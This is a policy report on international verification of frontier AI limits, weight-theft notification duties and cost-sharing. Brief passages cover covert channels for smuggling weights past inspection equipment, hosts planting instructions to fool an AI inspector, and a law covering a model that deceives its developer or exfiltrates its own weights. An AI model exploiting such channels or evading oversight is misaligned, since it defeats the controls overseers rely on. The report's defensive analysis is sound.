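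Sampling is much worse at catching rare violations. If a data centre produces a million answers a day and ten of them help design a weapon, checking 3,200 answers a day gives about a 3% chance of finding at least one of the ten on any given day, and about 62% over a month. Governments would have to decide how much uncertainty to accept, as with the number of test-ban inspections.

The pass-or-fail rule protects the weights well. At ten thousand one-bit verdicts a day, leaking 1,000 GB of weights would take about two million years. Signatures are a bigger risk, since some kinds contain random numbers in which a rigged machine could hide data. If each verdict's signature hid 256 bits, the weights would still take more than 8,000 years to leak, but a one-megabyte description of a secret training method could get out in about three days. The parties should use signatures that don't let the machine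 choose random numbers.

### What each side has to trust

The host has to trust that it has found every way the weights could leave the sealed room. It also has to trust its own guards, whom the inspecting state may try to bribe. That state's computers will have held the complete weights, so the host could never let the computers leave, even for repair.

The inspecting state has to trust that the taps cover every line and that there is no undeclared data centre. It must also trust the chips it uses for reruns, which is difficult because an exact rerun works best on the same kind of hardware the host used, which the host's country may have made. Baker and colleagues suggest several cross-checks, such as converting the code to run on the inspecting state's own chips. Imitating an AI chip in software would be safer, but one of their interviewees estimated the overhead at around 10,000 times.

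The taps need less trust. In Cankaya and colleagues' design, glass splitters send a copy of the light signal to each side, so each can check the other's equipment without being able to interfere with it. A device in the line also overwrites parts of the traffic where someone could hide a message. Some of those parts must contain random numbers, which the two sides choose together. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two, so neither side can steer the result. For example, if the host picks 1011 and the inspecting state picks 0110, the device writes a 1 wherever the digits differ and a 0 wherever they match, which gives 1101.

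### Where it can fail

The weakest point is the rerun, because a cheat can hide data in the small mismatches that the cluster has to tolerate. Cankaya and colleagues considered a site with 200,000 chips running at full capacity, where an attacker who controlled all the outputs could hide about 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a 1,000 GB model in under three days. Rinberg and colleagues' estimate of more than 200 days for a model of that size assumed much less traffic.

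That is a worst case, which software can avoid by making the model's answers exactly repeatable. The cluster then does not have to tolerate any mismatches. Cankaya and colleagues report that DeepSeek published such software for a frontier model in 2026, supposedly with little loss of speed.

Inspectors also need to distinguish cheating from innocent faults. At the failure rate Meta reported when training Llama 3, a site with 200,000 chips would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day. A host could blame cheating on one of these failures, but an inspecting state that treated every fault as a violation would soon wreck the agreement. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, calls for a procedure in which the host discloses more at each stage until both sides know whether the cause was error or deception.

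An inspecting state could use that procedure to spy, by reporting a false "fail" to see more of the model. *If you can't trust then verify* proposes reducing this risk by having the host's own computer repeat each audit alongside the inspecting state's computer, with a neutral third computer available to settle disagreements.

Training is harder to inspect than deployment. Each prompt and answer is a small, separate job, but rerunning a stretch of training from one checkpoint to the next could occupy the whole data centre. The rerun would also put the training code and data in the sealed room, exposing the developer's methods as well as its weights. A host might also forge a record of training that never took place, so inspectors would need further tests to detect this. Scher and Thiergart estimated that partial reruns of training were one to five years away.

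Smaller samples would help. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) presents a research system that divides a model into blocks of layers and records hashes of the numbers passing between them. An auditor can then rerun a few blocks in a protected processor instead of the whole computation. Alternatively, the host could prove mathematically that it ran the declared model, so the weights would not have to enter a shared cluster. But Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, note that full proofs take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters. At 300 seconds each, 3,200 checks run one after another would take eleven days. Their method needs less computation because it proves only randomly chosen parts, but it gives statistical confidence instead of certainty.

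### What engineers have built

The pilots so far have tested parts of this procedure. Harack says developers and oversight bodies could already use at scale the approach that Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and OpenMined demonstrated. But those organisations were cooperating, so the demonstration did not test the approach against a foreign intelligence service trying to steal the model.

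Two newer projects come closer to an inspection between rivals. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes both but gives no results from either. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with reruns on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The start-up Lucid Computing is testing verification methods on H100 servers against a government-funded red team, which controls the test plan and publishes its failures as well as its successes.

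Cankaya and colleagues have tested their gateway only in a software simulation, which handled about 39 megabits per second. A typical line at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, roughly 2,500 times as much. The researchers expect specialised hardware to close the gap, because engineers have already built similar traffic-cleaning devices that work at full speed. They estimate that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months, which would cost very little compared with a data centre.

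Commercial use of confidential computing is also limited. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined four major AI vendors and found that none offered Nvidia's version through the interfaces their customers use, although the H100 and B200 chips support it. Wider use would give attackers and researchers more chances to find flaws before a treaty depended on the technology.

### AI systems as inspectors

Human inspectors can follow up a suspicious finding, unlike a fixed test program, but they will remember what they saw. Baker and colleagues suggest AI auditors, because an AI system could investigate freely and then have its memory wiped. Scher and Thiergart imagine a jointly built "evaluations bot" that could retrain a model, examine its weights and report only a conclusion. They estimated in 2024 that AI systems might do this kind of confidential work within one to four years.

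Both sides would have to trust the AI inspector. Whoever trained it might have taught it to overlook certain violations. The host could also hide instructions to it in the code or data under review, and Scher and Thiergart say that AI systems would need to get better at resisting such manipulation. They add that models capable enough for some of the work may not be trustworthy.

The two sides may not need to trust the same AI, however. The inspecting state could bring its own AI into the sealed cluster, and the host wouldn't have to trust it as long as the host controlled the cluster's output and only a pass or fail result could leave. Having an AI that both sides trust would matter mainly when it reported a violation, because the host would want to know the reason and the explanation might contain secrets.

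Bringing an AI inspector can also put the inspecting state's weights at risk. If the United States sent its best closed model to inspect a Chinese laboratory, a copy of that model would be in a Chinese building. An open-weight inspector would have no secret weights to steal, but the host could download the same model and find ways to fool it. The inspecting state could make that harder by keeping its instructions to the model secret. For now, AI inspectors seem most useful for choosing what to examine more closely, with fixed tests used to determine whether the host has passed.

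### Whether weak security blocks verification

States can start verifying limits even while security is weak. Whistleblower programmes and interviews don't require moving the weights, and hashes of traffic reveal almost nothing about the weights. If a rival's intelligence service can already steal a model over the internet, well-designed inspection equipment may add little danger. A sealed cluster is harder to justify because it puts another complete copy of the weights in machines supplied by the rival.

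The larger problem is that the weaker a laboratory's security is, the less an inspecting state learns from a clean inspection. The sealed cluster can confirm that the declared data centre ran only approved models, but it cannot rule out that someone is running a stolen copy elsewhere.

Verification equipment could improve security because both require many of the same measures. The taps work only if the host has found every line out of the building, monitors who enters, and keeps the chips off every other network, all of which would also hinder thieves. Baker and colleagues add that a simpler, more secure operating system for AI chips would help protect weights as well as verify compliance.

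The equipment could also weaken security. The developer has to store every prompt and answer it might need for an audit, and then guard that large new archive. Sharing encryption keys with the taps could expose data that was previously safe. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* therefore proposes that the equipment be at least as secure as the data centre it monitors and withstand attacks by both the data centre's owner and the inspecting state.

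States could reduce these risks by installing the equipment in stages. They would begin by finding and metering every outgoing line, which protects the weights even if the talks collapse. They could then add taps that release only hashes. They would install the sealed cluster last, after red teams from both countries had failed to get a dummy file out of it.

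## Duties after weights have leaked

Caps and inspections make a theft less likely but can't rule one out. If a developer's weights leak, an agreement could require its state to tell the other parties, help contain the copies, pay for some of the damage, and accept new limits that account for the leak. No international text yet imposes these duties for weights. The Paris Declaration only commits its signatories to explore better incident reporting.

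### What companies did after known leaks

The publicly documented leaks mostly involve models well below today's frontier. In October 2022 hackers broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, an image-generation company, and its models soon circulated on BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server. Hobbyists blended the weights into new models, which others blended again. After LLaMA leaked in March 2023, Meta sent copyright takedown notices, and the code-hosting site GitHub removed a tool for downloading the model, but copies kept spreading. When a Mistral model leaked in 2024, the company's chief executive responded more mildly, suggesting only that the person who had posted it might credit Mistral.

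A more recent case involves Fireworks AI, a US company that runs and trains models for other businesses. It found one breach on 6 October 2026, and a second followed on 23 and 24 October through a cloud provider that hosted its development machines (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the intruders reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) describes the models as unfinished weights. None of these reports suggests that they were frontier models.

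Fireworks notified law enforcement, hired outside investigators, revoked the compromised credentials and suspended self-service transfers of datasets. One customer, the software company Notion, disconnected its systems and deleted its data from Fireworks. These steps could prevent another theft, but they did not affect the files the thieves already had.

The warnings also took a long time to reach customers. Notion says it heard about the incident on 2 November, nearly four weeks after Fireworks found the first breach. Four days later it learned that the intruders might have accessed customer data. A developer's weights can evidently leak through its host's supplier, so a duty to notify should cover every company that holds a copy.

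### A nuclear precedent for notification

When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union told other countries nothing for more than two days, until a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. Five months later, states adopted the IAEA's *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (1986), which came into force a month later.

The convention applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release may cross a border and matter for another country's safety, even if nobody has been hurt. The state must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and any states that may be physically affected, giving the nature, time and, where appropriate, exact location of the accident. It must then promptly supply what it knows about the cause, the likely development and the protective measures, and update this as the situation changes. Each party must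 have a contact point that is always available.

Those rules would carry over to weights quite well. A first notice could give the date of the theft, what the model can do, whether the copy is complete and whether anyone has posted it publicly. A later notice could explain the cause.

A leak of model weights differs from a nuclear accident in two important ways. Fallout follows the wind, so a government can estimate which countries need a warning, whereas a thief can use a stolen model against any country. A leak is also easier to hide. The Soviet Union could not have hidden Chernobyl for long, because the fallout set off radiation alarms in Sweden. Stolen weights set off no such alarm, so a government might hide their loss for years.

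### Deadlines in AI laws

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. But under the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA's archive of AI laws, the theft of weights qualifies only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A developer would therefore usually not have to report the theft of even its best model until someone was hurt.

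The law also requires notice within 24 hours to a suitable authority, such as the police, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This doesn't clearly solve the problem, because the event must already be a critical safety incident. That definition separately covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law might therefore require a report if a model smuggled out its own weights, but not if a person stole the same file.

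As passed in 2025, New York's RAISE Act went further than California's law. It covered the theft, accidental release or escape of weights if there was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which the governor signed in March, replaced this with California's requirement that the incident cause injury. It kept a 72-hour reporting deadline, which starts when the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Developers report to an office in the Department of Financial Services. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first failure to report and $3 million for later ones, according to IRMI, an insurance education publisher.

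A federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would drop the injury condition. Its July draft counts any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident. The EU's code of practice already omits that condition and asks developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of weights, to the AI Office within five days.

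| Text | When a loss must be reported | Who receives the first notice | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Notification Convention | A radioactive release may affect another state | The IAEA and states that may be affected | "Forthwith" |
| EU code | A serious breach, including exfiltration of weights | AI Office | 5 days |
| SB 53 | Theft of weights causes death or bodily injury | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
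| RAISE Act, as amended | Theft of weights causes death or bodily injury | Office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

An article republished by GCSP proposes a common reporting window of about 72 hours for incidents, including the exfiltration of weights. It says this would match nuclear power practice, but the nuclear convention is stricter. It also lists the theft of weights as reportable under SB 53, without mentioning that the law requires the theft to result in death or injury.

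The difference between 72 hours and 15 days could be large if a thief posts the file publicly. Downloading 1,000 GB over a 100-megabit-per-second line takes about 22 hours. If the number of copies doubled every day, one copy would become eight after three days and 32,768 after fifteen. A thief who keeps the file private won't spread copies this way, but can start using it immediately.

None of these AI laws requires anyone to tell a foreign government. California may pass reports to federal and state authorities, and New York may pass them to "other governmental entities". A treaty would need to add notification from one state to another, which is the first step in the nuclear convention.

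### Warning others without helping the thief

A government that reports a theft admits that its laboratories are vulnerable. It may also alert the thief, who could then move the files, destroy evidence or use the model sooner than planned. If the government stays silent, other countries won't know that they need to protect their hospitals and power grids, and thieves may use the same method against other laboratories.

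Copying the nuclear convention unchanged would make this worse. It lets a state provide follow-up details in confidence, but the IAEA must forward the original notice to all parties, and in an AI agreement one of those parties may have stolen the weights.

Under a better system, the notice to other governments would cover what the stolen model can do and whether it is spreading. It would omit details that expose the victim and that other governments rarely need, such as which employee's account the thief used or how investigators discovered the theft. The notice could go to one security-cleared contact in each country, and the victim could withhold the name of its suspect.

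Delaying public disclosure of a leak is reasonable while investigators trace the copies, but the delay should be short, and it protects little once the weights are public. In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule that lets listed companies postpone public disclosure of a serious cyberattack for 30 days if the attorney general finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The attorney general can extend the delay. An AI agreement could allow similar delays but still require confidential notice to governments within a day or two.

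In September 2026, three US security agencies publicly accused six China-based companies of copying American models through distillation, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The case did not involve weights, but it suggests that a government can care more about naming the culprit than about hiding what it knows.

Companies can share some warnings without admitting that their weights were stolen. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body made up of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed an agreement that allows them to exchange information about vulnerabilities, dangerous capabilities and threats, including attempts to gain unauthorised access to models. One company could therefore warn the others about an attacker's methods within hours, without saying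 whether the attack had succeeded.

The agreement is voluntary and doesn't require a member to disclose a theft. The Future of Life Institute (2025) noted that it was unclear how members implement and use it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* has since reported that members have shared vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), and that the Forum plans to include other frontier companies. No Chinese developer currently takes part.

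The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that companies will share less if doing so exposes them to penalties or triggers a duty to report. The Forum's members would benefit from light rules, but the concern is real. The paper also argues that deadlines should not assume a company has already found the root cause. A short first notice followed by updates, as in the nuclear convention, would meet that objection without letting companies stay silent for weeks.

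In the United States, pilots and others can send confidential safety reports to NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report within ten days. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes. An AI agreement could protect laboratories in a similar way when they report near misses, such as a break-in where the intruder reached the server but failed to copy the weights. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines the design of reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries, including near-miss reporting and anonymity.

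Employees also need protection in case their company or government decides to hide a theft. SB 53 provides for reports from employees, but the final RAISE Act omits the whistleblower protections that earlier drafts included, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

### Containing copies that nobody can recall

Containment can make a leaked model harder to find and more expensive to run. Takedown requests work only on websites whose owners will respond, and they work best in the first hours, before many people have the file. They do little against BitTorrent or private copies. A treaty could require each party to have an authority that can order removal the same day, so that developers don't have to argue about copyright in dozens of countries.

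Hosting services would also have to recognise the model after someone has altered it, so an exact fingerprint, which any alteration would change, would not work. Fine-tuning usually changes most weights only slightly, so the developer could give hosts a secret sample of, say, 10,000 weights and their positions to compare with uploaded files. For a trillion-weight model, the sample would contain one weight in 100 million, far too few to help a thief. But someone could defeat the check by rearranging the model's internal units, which changes the weights' positions without changing the model's answers. Hosts would need more sophisticated comparisons to catch this.

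Cloud providers could refuse to run the model, which would deny a thief the easiest way to use it on a large scale. Three of the Forum's members belong to companies with major cloud businesses, and those companies could start without a treaty. To detect the model, providers would have to inspect customers' files or rely on signed records from the chips, and many customers would object. Checking customers' identities isn't enough, because criminals hijack legitimate accounts. Greig reports that Google's investigators found such hijackers running up more than $100,000 in charges in a day, and the Fireworks intruders ran their own workload on the company's machines. Refusal by cloud providers also wouldn't stop a thief who had sixteen chips of their own to run the model on.

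Helping likely targets prepare is probably more useful than tracking down copies of the weights. The developer still has the original model and can use it to look for the software flaws that the thief is likely to find. A treaty could require the developer to do this immediately and report the flaws to the software's makers, starting with software used by hospitals, power grids and water systems. The developer should also warn its customers, because someone with the weights can more easily work out how to trick the version they use.

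This approach works less well for biological threats. Governments could ask DNA synthesis companies to screen customers more strictly, and could stockpile tests and protective equipment, but nobody can immunize a population against an unknown pathogen in a week.

Responding to a leak takes people and preparation. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a duty to report incidents does not create the capacity to respond to them. An agreement should therefore require rehearsals, in which one state announces a simulated theft and the other states measure how long the warning takes to reach cloud companies and hospitals.

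### Compensation and the incentive to stay silent

The nuclear convention does not require compensation. After Chernobyl, several governments reserved the right to claim compensation from the Soviet Union, but none made a claim. If weights were stolen, a victim would also struggle to prove that the leak caused a particular attack.

States could avoid much of that difficulty by compensating one another for the cost of responding to a leak, whether or not an attack follows. In a partial precedent, the Soviet Union paid Canada C$3 million after a Soviet nuclear-powered satellite broke up over northern Canada in 1978. Canada had claimed about C$6 million, mainly for finding and removing the debris. After a weight leak, the equivalent costs would be emergency patching, extra monitoring and removing copies.

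Requiring compensation could discourage governments from reporting leaks, though. Suppose a leak costs other states $500 million to deal with, and a government that hides it has a 20% chance of being found out and charged the full amount. Hiding the leak then has an expected cost of $100 million, so a government that thinks only about money will report it only if reporting costs less than that. The less likely others are to discover a theft, the bigger the discount for reporting it has to be. Since weight thefts are easy to hide, a treaty should charge governments little or nothing if they report promptly and reserve heavy payments for those that conceal a leak.

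### New limits for a world with the model loose

A leak can make an agreement's limits too generous. If a trillion-parameter model leaked, for example, the parties to the MIRI draft could cut its exemption for unmonitored chips from 16 H100-equivalents to four. Four H100s have 320 GB of memory, too little for that model even at half a byte per parameter, and they would take about 29 days to perform 10^22 FLOP of further training, compared with 7.3 days for 16. The parties would also have to limit memory, because the lower limit would still exempt about 26 of the slower H20 chips, which together have almost 2,500 GB.

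Thousands of universities and small companies might then have to register their hardware, and the thief would probably not be among them. That burden is easier to justify for a model that could help design a pathogen than for one that is only good at office work.

Other developers may need stronger security after a leak, especially if the stolen model is good at hacking. The developer whose model leaked can stop guarding its remaining copies once anyone can download the weights, but should keep guarding them if only one intelligence service has the weights.

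Some states will want looser limits instead. A government that believes its rival has stolen a frontier model may demand permission to train an equally strong one for defence. The demand may be justified, but granting it would give states that dislike the agreement a reason to stage or exaggerate a leak. Emergency changes should therefore only tighten the limits, and should expire unless the parties renew them. The MIRI draft similarly lets its technical body lower training thresholds for thirty days. Any loosening should require the parties' consent and evidence that the theft took place. To provide that evidence, the victim would have to reveal more than it did in its first confidential notice.

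## Who pays, and what the duties mean for poorer states and small developers

Some states have far more money than others to spend on guarding weights. A government that can't afford the duties, or thinks they favour richer countries, may refuse to join, leaving any weights held there easier to steal. Sharing the cost is difficult because there appears to be no public estimate of the total cost of protecting a frontier developer against a capable intelligence agency.

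### The price of high security

The largest published figure is "tens of billions" for building full-scale SL5 data centres. It comes from Nevo's proposal for a US security programme, released by the think tank IFP. The figure presumably includes the data centres themselves, so the extra cost of SL5 security is smaller by an unknown amount.

Lower security levels are much cheaper. Anthropic (2026) said it had introduced its current safeguards, which cover misuse as well as theft, "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". It gave no figure and warned that the costs might not stay reasonable for more capable models.

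| Cost | Published estimate |
|---|---|
| Isolated and shielded buildings | Tens of billions of dollars for full-scale US facilities, with no separate figure for security |
| Vetted staff | None known |
| Special chips and network equipment | None known |
| Outside audits | From $300,000 for a short audit to several million dollars a year |
| Late opening of a data centre | More than $500 million for a year's delay at a 100-megawatt US site |
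| Slower research | None known |
| Lost foreign staff | None known |

The audit figures come from *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which describes them as having "very high uncertainty". Even the top of that range is small for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars training a model.

Buildings cost far more. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for continuous walls, floors and ceilings, radio shielding and double-door entrances, and it prohibits windows unless safety codes require them. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* notes that such features are simpler and cheaper to build in than to add later. Including them could still delay a site's opening. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* bases its estimate for late opening on slow permits and power connections, but an operator loses the income whatever the cause. If the loss grows evenly over the year,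 a three-month delay for security work would cost about $125 million.

The SL5 draft's two-person rule for the most secure areas allows a rough estimate of staff costs. Keeping two people in one area around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, or about ten employees at 36 hours each. At $300,000 a year per employee, staffing one area would cost about $3 million a year, excluding vetting.

Hardware may be the hardest item for a small developer to buy. Developers must work with chipmakers years in advance to get chips with the protections in the SL5 draft. Nvidia might redesign a chip for its biggest customers, but probably not for a start-up.

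### Slower research and lost staff

The SL5 draft bans interactive coding in the areas that hold the weights, so researchers could not write a few lines, run them on the model and adjust them. They would have to get every program tested and signed before running it. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart said that dividing staff into strict compartments, as US intelligence agencies do, would have "prohibitive productivity costs", and that few engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert.

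Nobody seems to have measured this slowdown, but even a short one could be expensive. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser quoted in Willison (2026), points out that developers recoup much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. A developer that expects to earn $600 million during a six-month lead would lose about $100 million if security work delayed the release by one month and its rivals kept to their schedules.

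In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage responds to people who think protection would slow research too much to be worthwhile. Brundage accepts that keeping out sophisticated states is very hard, but considers weights a good target for protection. Rules that isolate only the weights should slow research less than rules that isolate all of a developer's work, but they would leave algorithmic secrets more exposed.

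In June 2026, a US export control directive on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig noted. The government ended the directive after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. No public figure exists for the work Anthropic lost. A permanent ban on foreign employees' access would do more damage. Thiergart believes that non-citizens hold critical technical positions at US laboratories and that nobody could replace them.

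Many of those who discuss these costs have a stake in them. *AI Security Priorities* recommends more red-teaming and auditing, and discloses that several of its contributors work for a company that sells both. Developers have the opposite incentive and may exaggerate the costs to avoid regulation. A treaty body would need its own estimates, based on real sites.

### Developers or taxpayers

Developers profit from their models, so it seems fair for them to pay to guard them. But a company left to itself will probably spend too little on security, because it bears only part of the harm from a theft and falls behind its rivals if it spends heavily and they don't. A treaty that bound all the leading developers would remove that competitive disadvantage, but each company would still bear only part of the harm.

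Nuclear law offers one model for dividing the cost between companies and governments. US regulations require nuclear plants to pay for guards who can repel terrorists, but not to defend against an attack by a foreign state, which is the government's job. AI developers could likewise pay for security up to about SL3, and governments could help with the measures needed to stop intelligence agencies. *AI Security Priorities* similarly recommends public investment in measures that companies can't justify commercially. Thiergart suggests cheaper incentives, such as better access to electricity for developers that reach a certain security level.

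This division works less well internationally. The United States and China could afford to subsidise SL4 for their own laboratories, but a smaller country with one promising developer might not be able to. Public subsidies could therefore widen the leaders' advantage even if the treaty applied the same rules to everyone.

### Developers only, or every host

The cost to poorer states depends mostly on who the duty covers. If it covers only the largest developers, most states have nothing to secure. They would need a contact point for leak warnings and perhaps a short law, but no guarded data centres.

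A duty on every host of frontier weights would apply much more widely. In 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, and Google announced a $15 billion AI hub in Visakhapatnam, India. If either site held unpublished frontier weights, its operator would have to meet the standard and the local government would have to inspect it.

The total cost of the standard depends heavily on how many sites it covers. Suppose five developers have two sites each and the standard adds $50 million a year to the cost of each site. The total is $500 million a year. If the developers also place their models at 30 cloud sites in other countries, the total rises to $2 billion, and those countries have to find inspectors for the 30 sites.

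Leaving out the cloud sites would save money but weaken the agreement. IAPS expects many AI data centres to be built outside the West because of shortages of energy and permits, and considers those sites especially vulnerable. Any one of them could leak a complete model.

Scher and Thiergart propose keeping weights at very few sites to make monitoring easier, which would also make the weights cheaper to guard. A hospital in Nairobi could still use a model hosted abroad over the internet with little delay. But Kenya would miss out on the investment and jobs that come with hosting, and a foreign government could cut off the hospital's access.

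The fairest rule is probably to make the developer pay for security wherever it sends a copy of the weights, while the host government pays only for its inspectors. Hosts then could not undercut each other by offering cheap, badly guarded sites. Some developers would send fewer copies to poorer countries as a result, so countries where security is expensive would still be at a disadvantage.

### Objections from outside the leading group

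Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, warn that overly strict standards may favour well-resourced companies and keep smaller ones out of the market. Much of the cost is fixed, so spending $50 million a year on security would take 0.25% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion, but 25% of the revenue of one that earns $200 million. Mitch and colleagues found a similar pattern in US defence contracting, where many start-ups with fewer than 50 employees say that security rules are a significant barrier, and some have given up defence work.

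Several governments have argued more broadly that rich countries should not decide who gets advanced AI. In its 2023 AI governance initiative, China opposed exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI development. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, which had more than 140 co-sponsors. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that governance also meant ensuring access for all, especially in the Global South, and called for open-source systems.

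The US Diffusion Rule gave these governments a specific reason to object. It exempted 18 close partners from most of its limits on chip imports but capped how many chips most other countries, including India, Poland and Switzerland, could buy. When the Commerce Department stopped enforcing the rule, it said that treating dozens of countries as second-tier would have damaged US relations with them.

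India made a similar complaint about nuclear weapons. In 1998 Jaswant Singh, an adviser to its prime minister, described the Non-Proliferation Treaty as "nuclear apartheid" because it let five states keep weapons that it denied to everyone else. India never joined. An AI agreement that let only two or three countries hold the best models could lose important hosts in the same way. However, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have all joined Pax Silica, the US-led supply chain initiative, which suggests they will accept some security rules in return for chips and investment.

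Other critics worry about the effect on open-weight models. In 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that closing models would leave start-ups, universities and small businesses behind while doing little to stop capable states, which could steal the weights anyway. A year later he said Meta would need to be careful about what it released. A report from the Centre for Future Generations says the French developer Mistral presents open weights as a route to national sovereignty in AI. It also cites GitHub data showing a surge in contributors to AI projects from Asia, Africa and Latin America. GitHub linked the surge indirectly to the availability of open tools.

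These companies benefit commercially from open release, but small developers do rely on open models. A treaty duty to guard unpublished weights wouldn't take any open model away from small developers, but a limit on releasing dangerous models would restrict what they can use, and they might reasonably ask for something in return.

### Who would suffer most from a leak

A leaked model can harm a country more than the security rules that would have prevented the leak. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that stolen weights pose risks similar to those of open-weight models, potentially without any of the mitigations. Countries with weak cyber defences would have the most trouble coping.

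According to World Bank figures reported in The New Statesman's *World Bank reports high cyber risks in emerging economies* (2026), 77% of the emerging and developing economies with the highest financial-sector risks have weak cybersecurity capacity, compared with 12% of high-income countries. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap because it sets only the riskiest poorer economies against high-income countries in general. The World Bank also warns that frontier models can find and exploit software flaws quickly and on a large scale.

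Costa Rica suffered an attack of this kind in 2022, though it involved no stolen model. The criminal group Conti disabled computer systems at the finance ministry and other agencies, and the president declared a national emergency. The United States later provided $25 million to strengthen the country's defences. If a leaked model let criminals attack 20 such countries at once, donors might not be able to help them all.

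The Centre for Future Generations also warns that, without investment in safety, the accessibility of open models "risks turning into exposure". This is a strong argument for preventing leaks, but it doesn't justify making poorer states pay. They would be among those to benefit most from better security at laboratories in California or Hangzhou, yet they don't control those laboratories and receive little of the profit.

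### Exemptions, deadlines and shared sites

Exempting small companies is the simplest remedy but also the riskiest, because if every large laboratory is well guarded, a small one with a comparable model becomes the obvious target. Mitch and colleagues describe the same problem in the electricity grid, where underinvestment by one utility can endanger the rest. They recommend matching requirements to both risk and an organisation's capacity. A treaty could therefore exempt developers with weak models and help small developers protect strong ones.

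Longer deadlines worked for the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It gave developing countries ten extra years to phase out the main ones and later set up a fund to pay for the change. But a factory that uses these chemicals for another year does limited extra damage, whereas a laboratory that stays insecure for another year may lose all its weights. Extra time is therefore safer for passing laws and training inspectors than for guarding weights. A host that isn't ready to guard a copy could wait to receive one.

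A shortage of assessors can also keep hosts from meeting a deadline. Mitch and colleagues report that the US programme for approving cloud services, FedRAMP, struggled to keep up with applications, so some agencies used uncertified services. A long queue at a treaty body would hurt small hosts most, because large companies can afford to leave a building empty while they wait.

Several developers could share one secure site and split the fixed costs. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 sites that engineers could build today with proven technology. The design has limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A group of smaller states might use such a site to run a sensitive model for disease control. The site would not help a developer that needs to train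 new models.

### Access in return for security

Leading states could promise cheap or guaranteed use of their models to countries that accept security duties or give up hosting. Under a similar bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that renounced nuclear weapons kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, but many have since complained that suppliers restricted exports anyway.

The June directive would make such a promise hard to believe. A country whose tax office or hospitals relied on Fable 5 would have lost access overnight because of a decision in Washington. A credible guarantee would need a minimum notice period, at least two suppliers in different countries, and perhaps a reserve of computing power controlled by the treaty body, similar to the IAEA's fuel reserve in Kazakhstan. The supplier would still need the ability to block dangerous requests, and the parties would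 have to agree in advance on what counted as dangerous.

Many poorer states could benefit from using a model over the internet while the supplier keeps the weights, because this costs far less than training or guarding a model themselves. The arrangement is less attractive to India and Brazil, which want developers of their own.

### What assistance funds have achieved

The IAEA set up its Nuclear Security Fund in 2002, after the September 11 attacks, to help states protect nuclear and radioactive material. It has paid for training, expert visits, better locks and alarms, and equipment for detecting smuggled material. By 2013 the agency had trained more than 12,000 people from over 120 countries and supplied about 3,000 detection instruments. It also helped countries prepare to host large events, including the 2010 football World Cup in South Africa.

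Those figures measure the fund's activity, not how many thefts it prevented, which may be impossible to know. The fund depends on voluntary contributions, and donors often specify how the agency must use them, so its priorities partly reflect theirs.

Resolution 1540, which requires states to secure materials for weapons of mass destruction, has a weaker system of assistance. Its committee passes requests to governments and organisations that might help, but has no large fund of its own. Nearly every UN member has sent the committee at least one report, and many have passed new laws, but many requests for help have never been matched with a donor.

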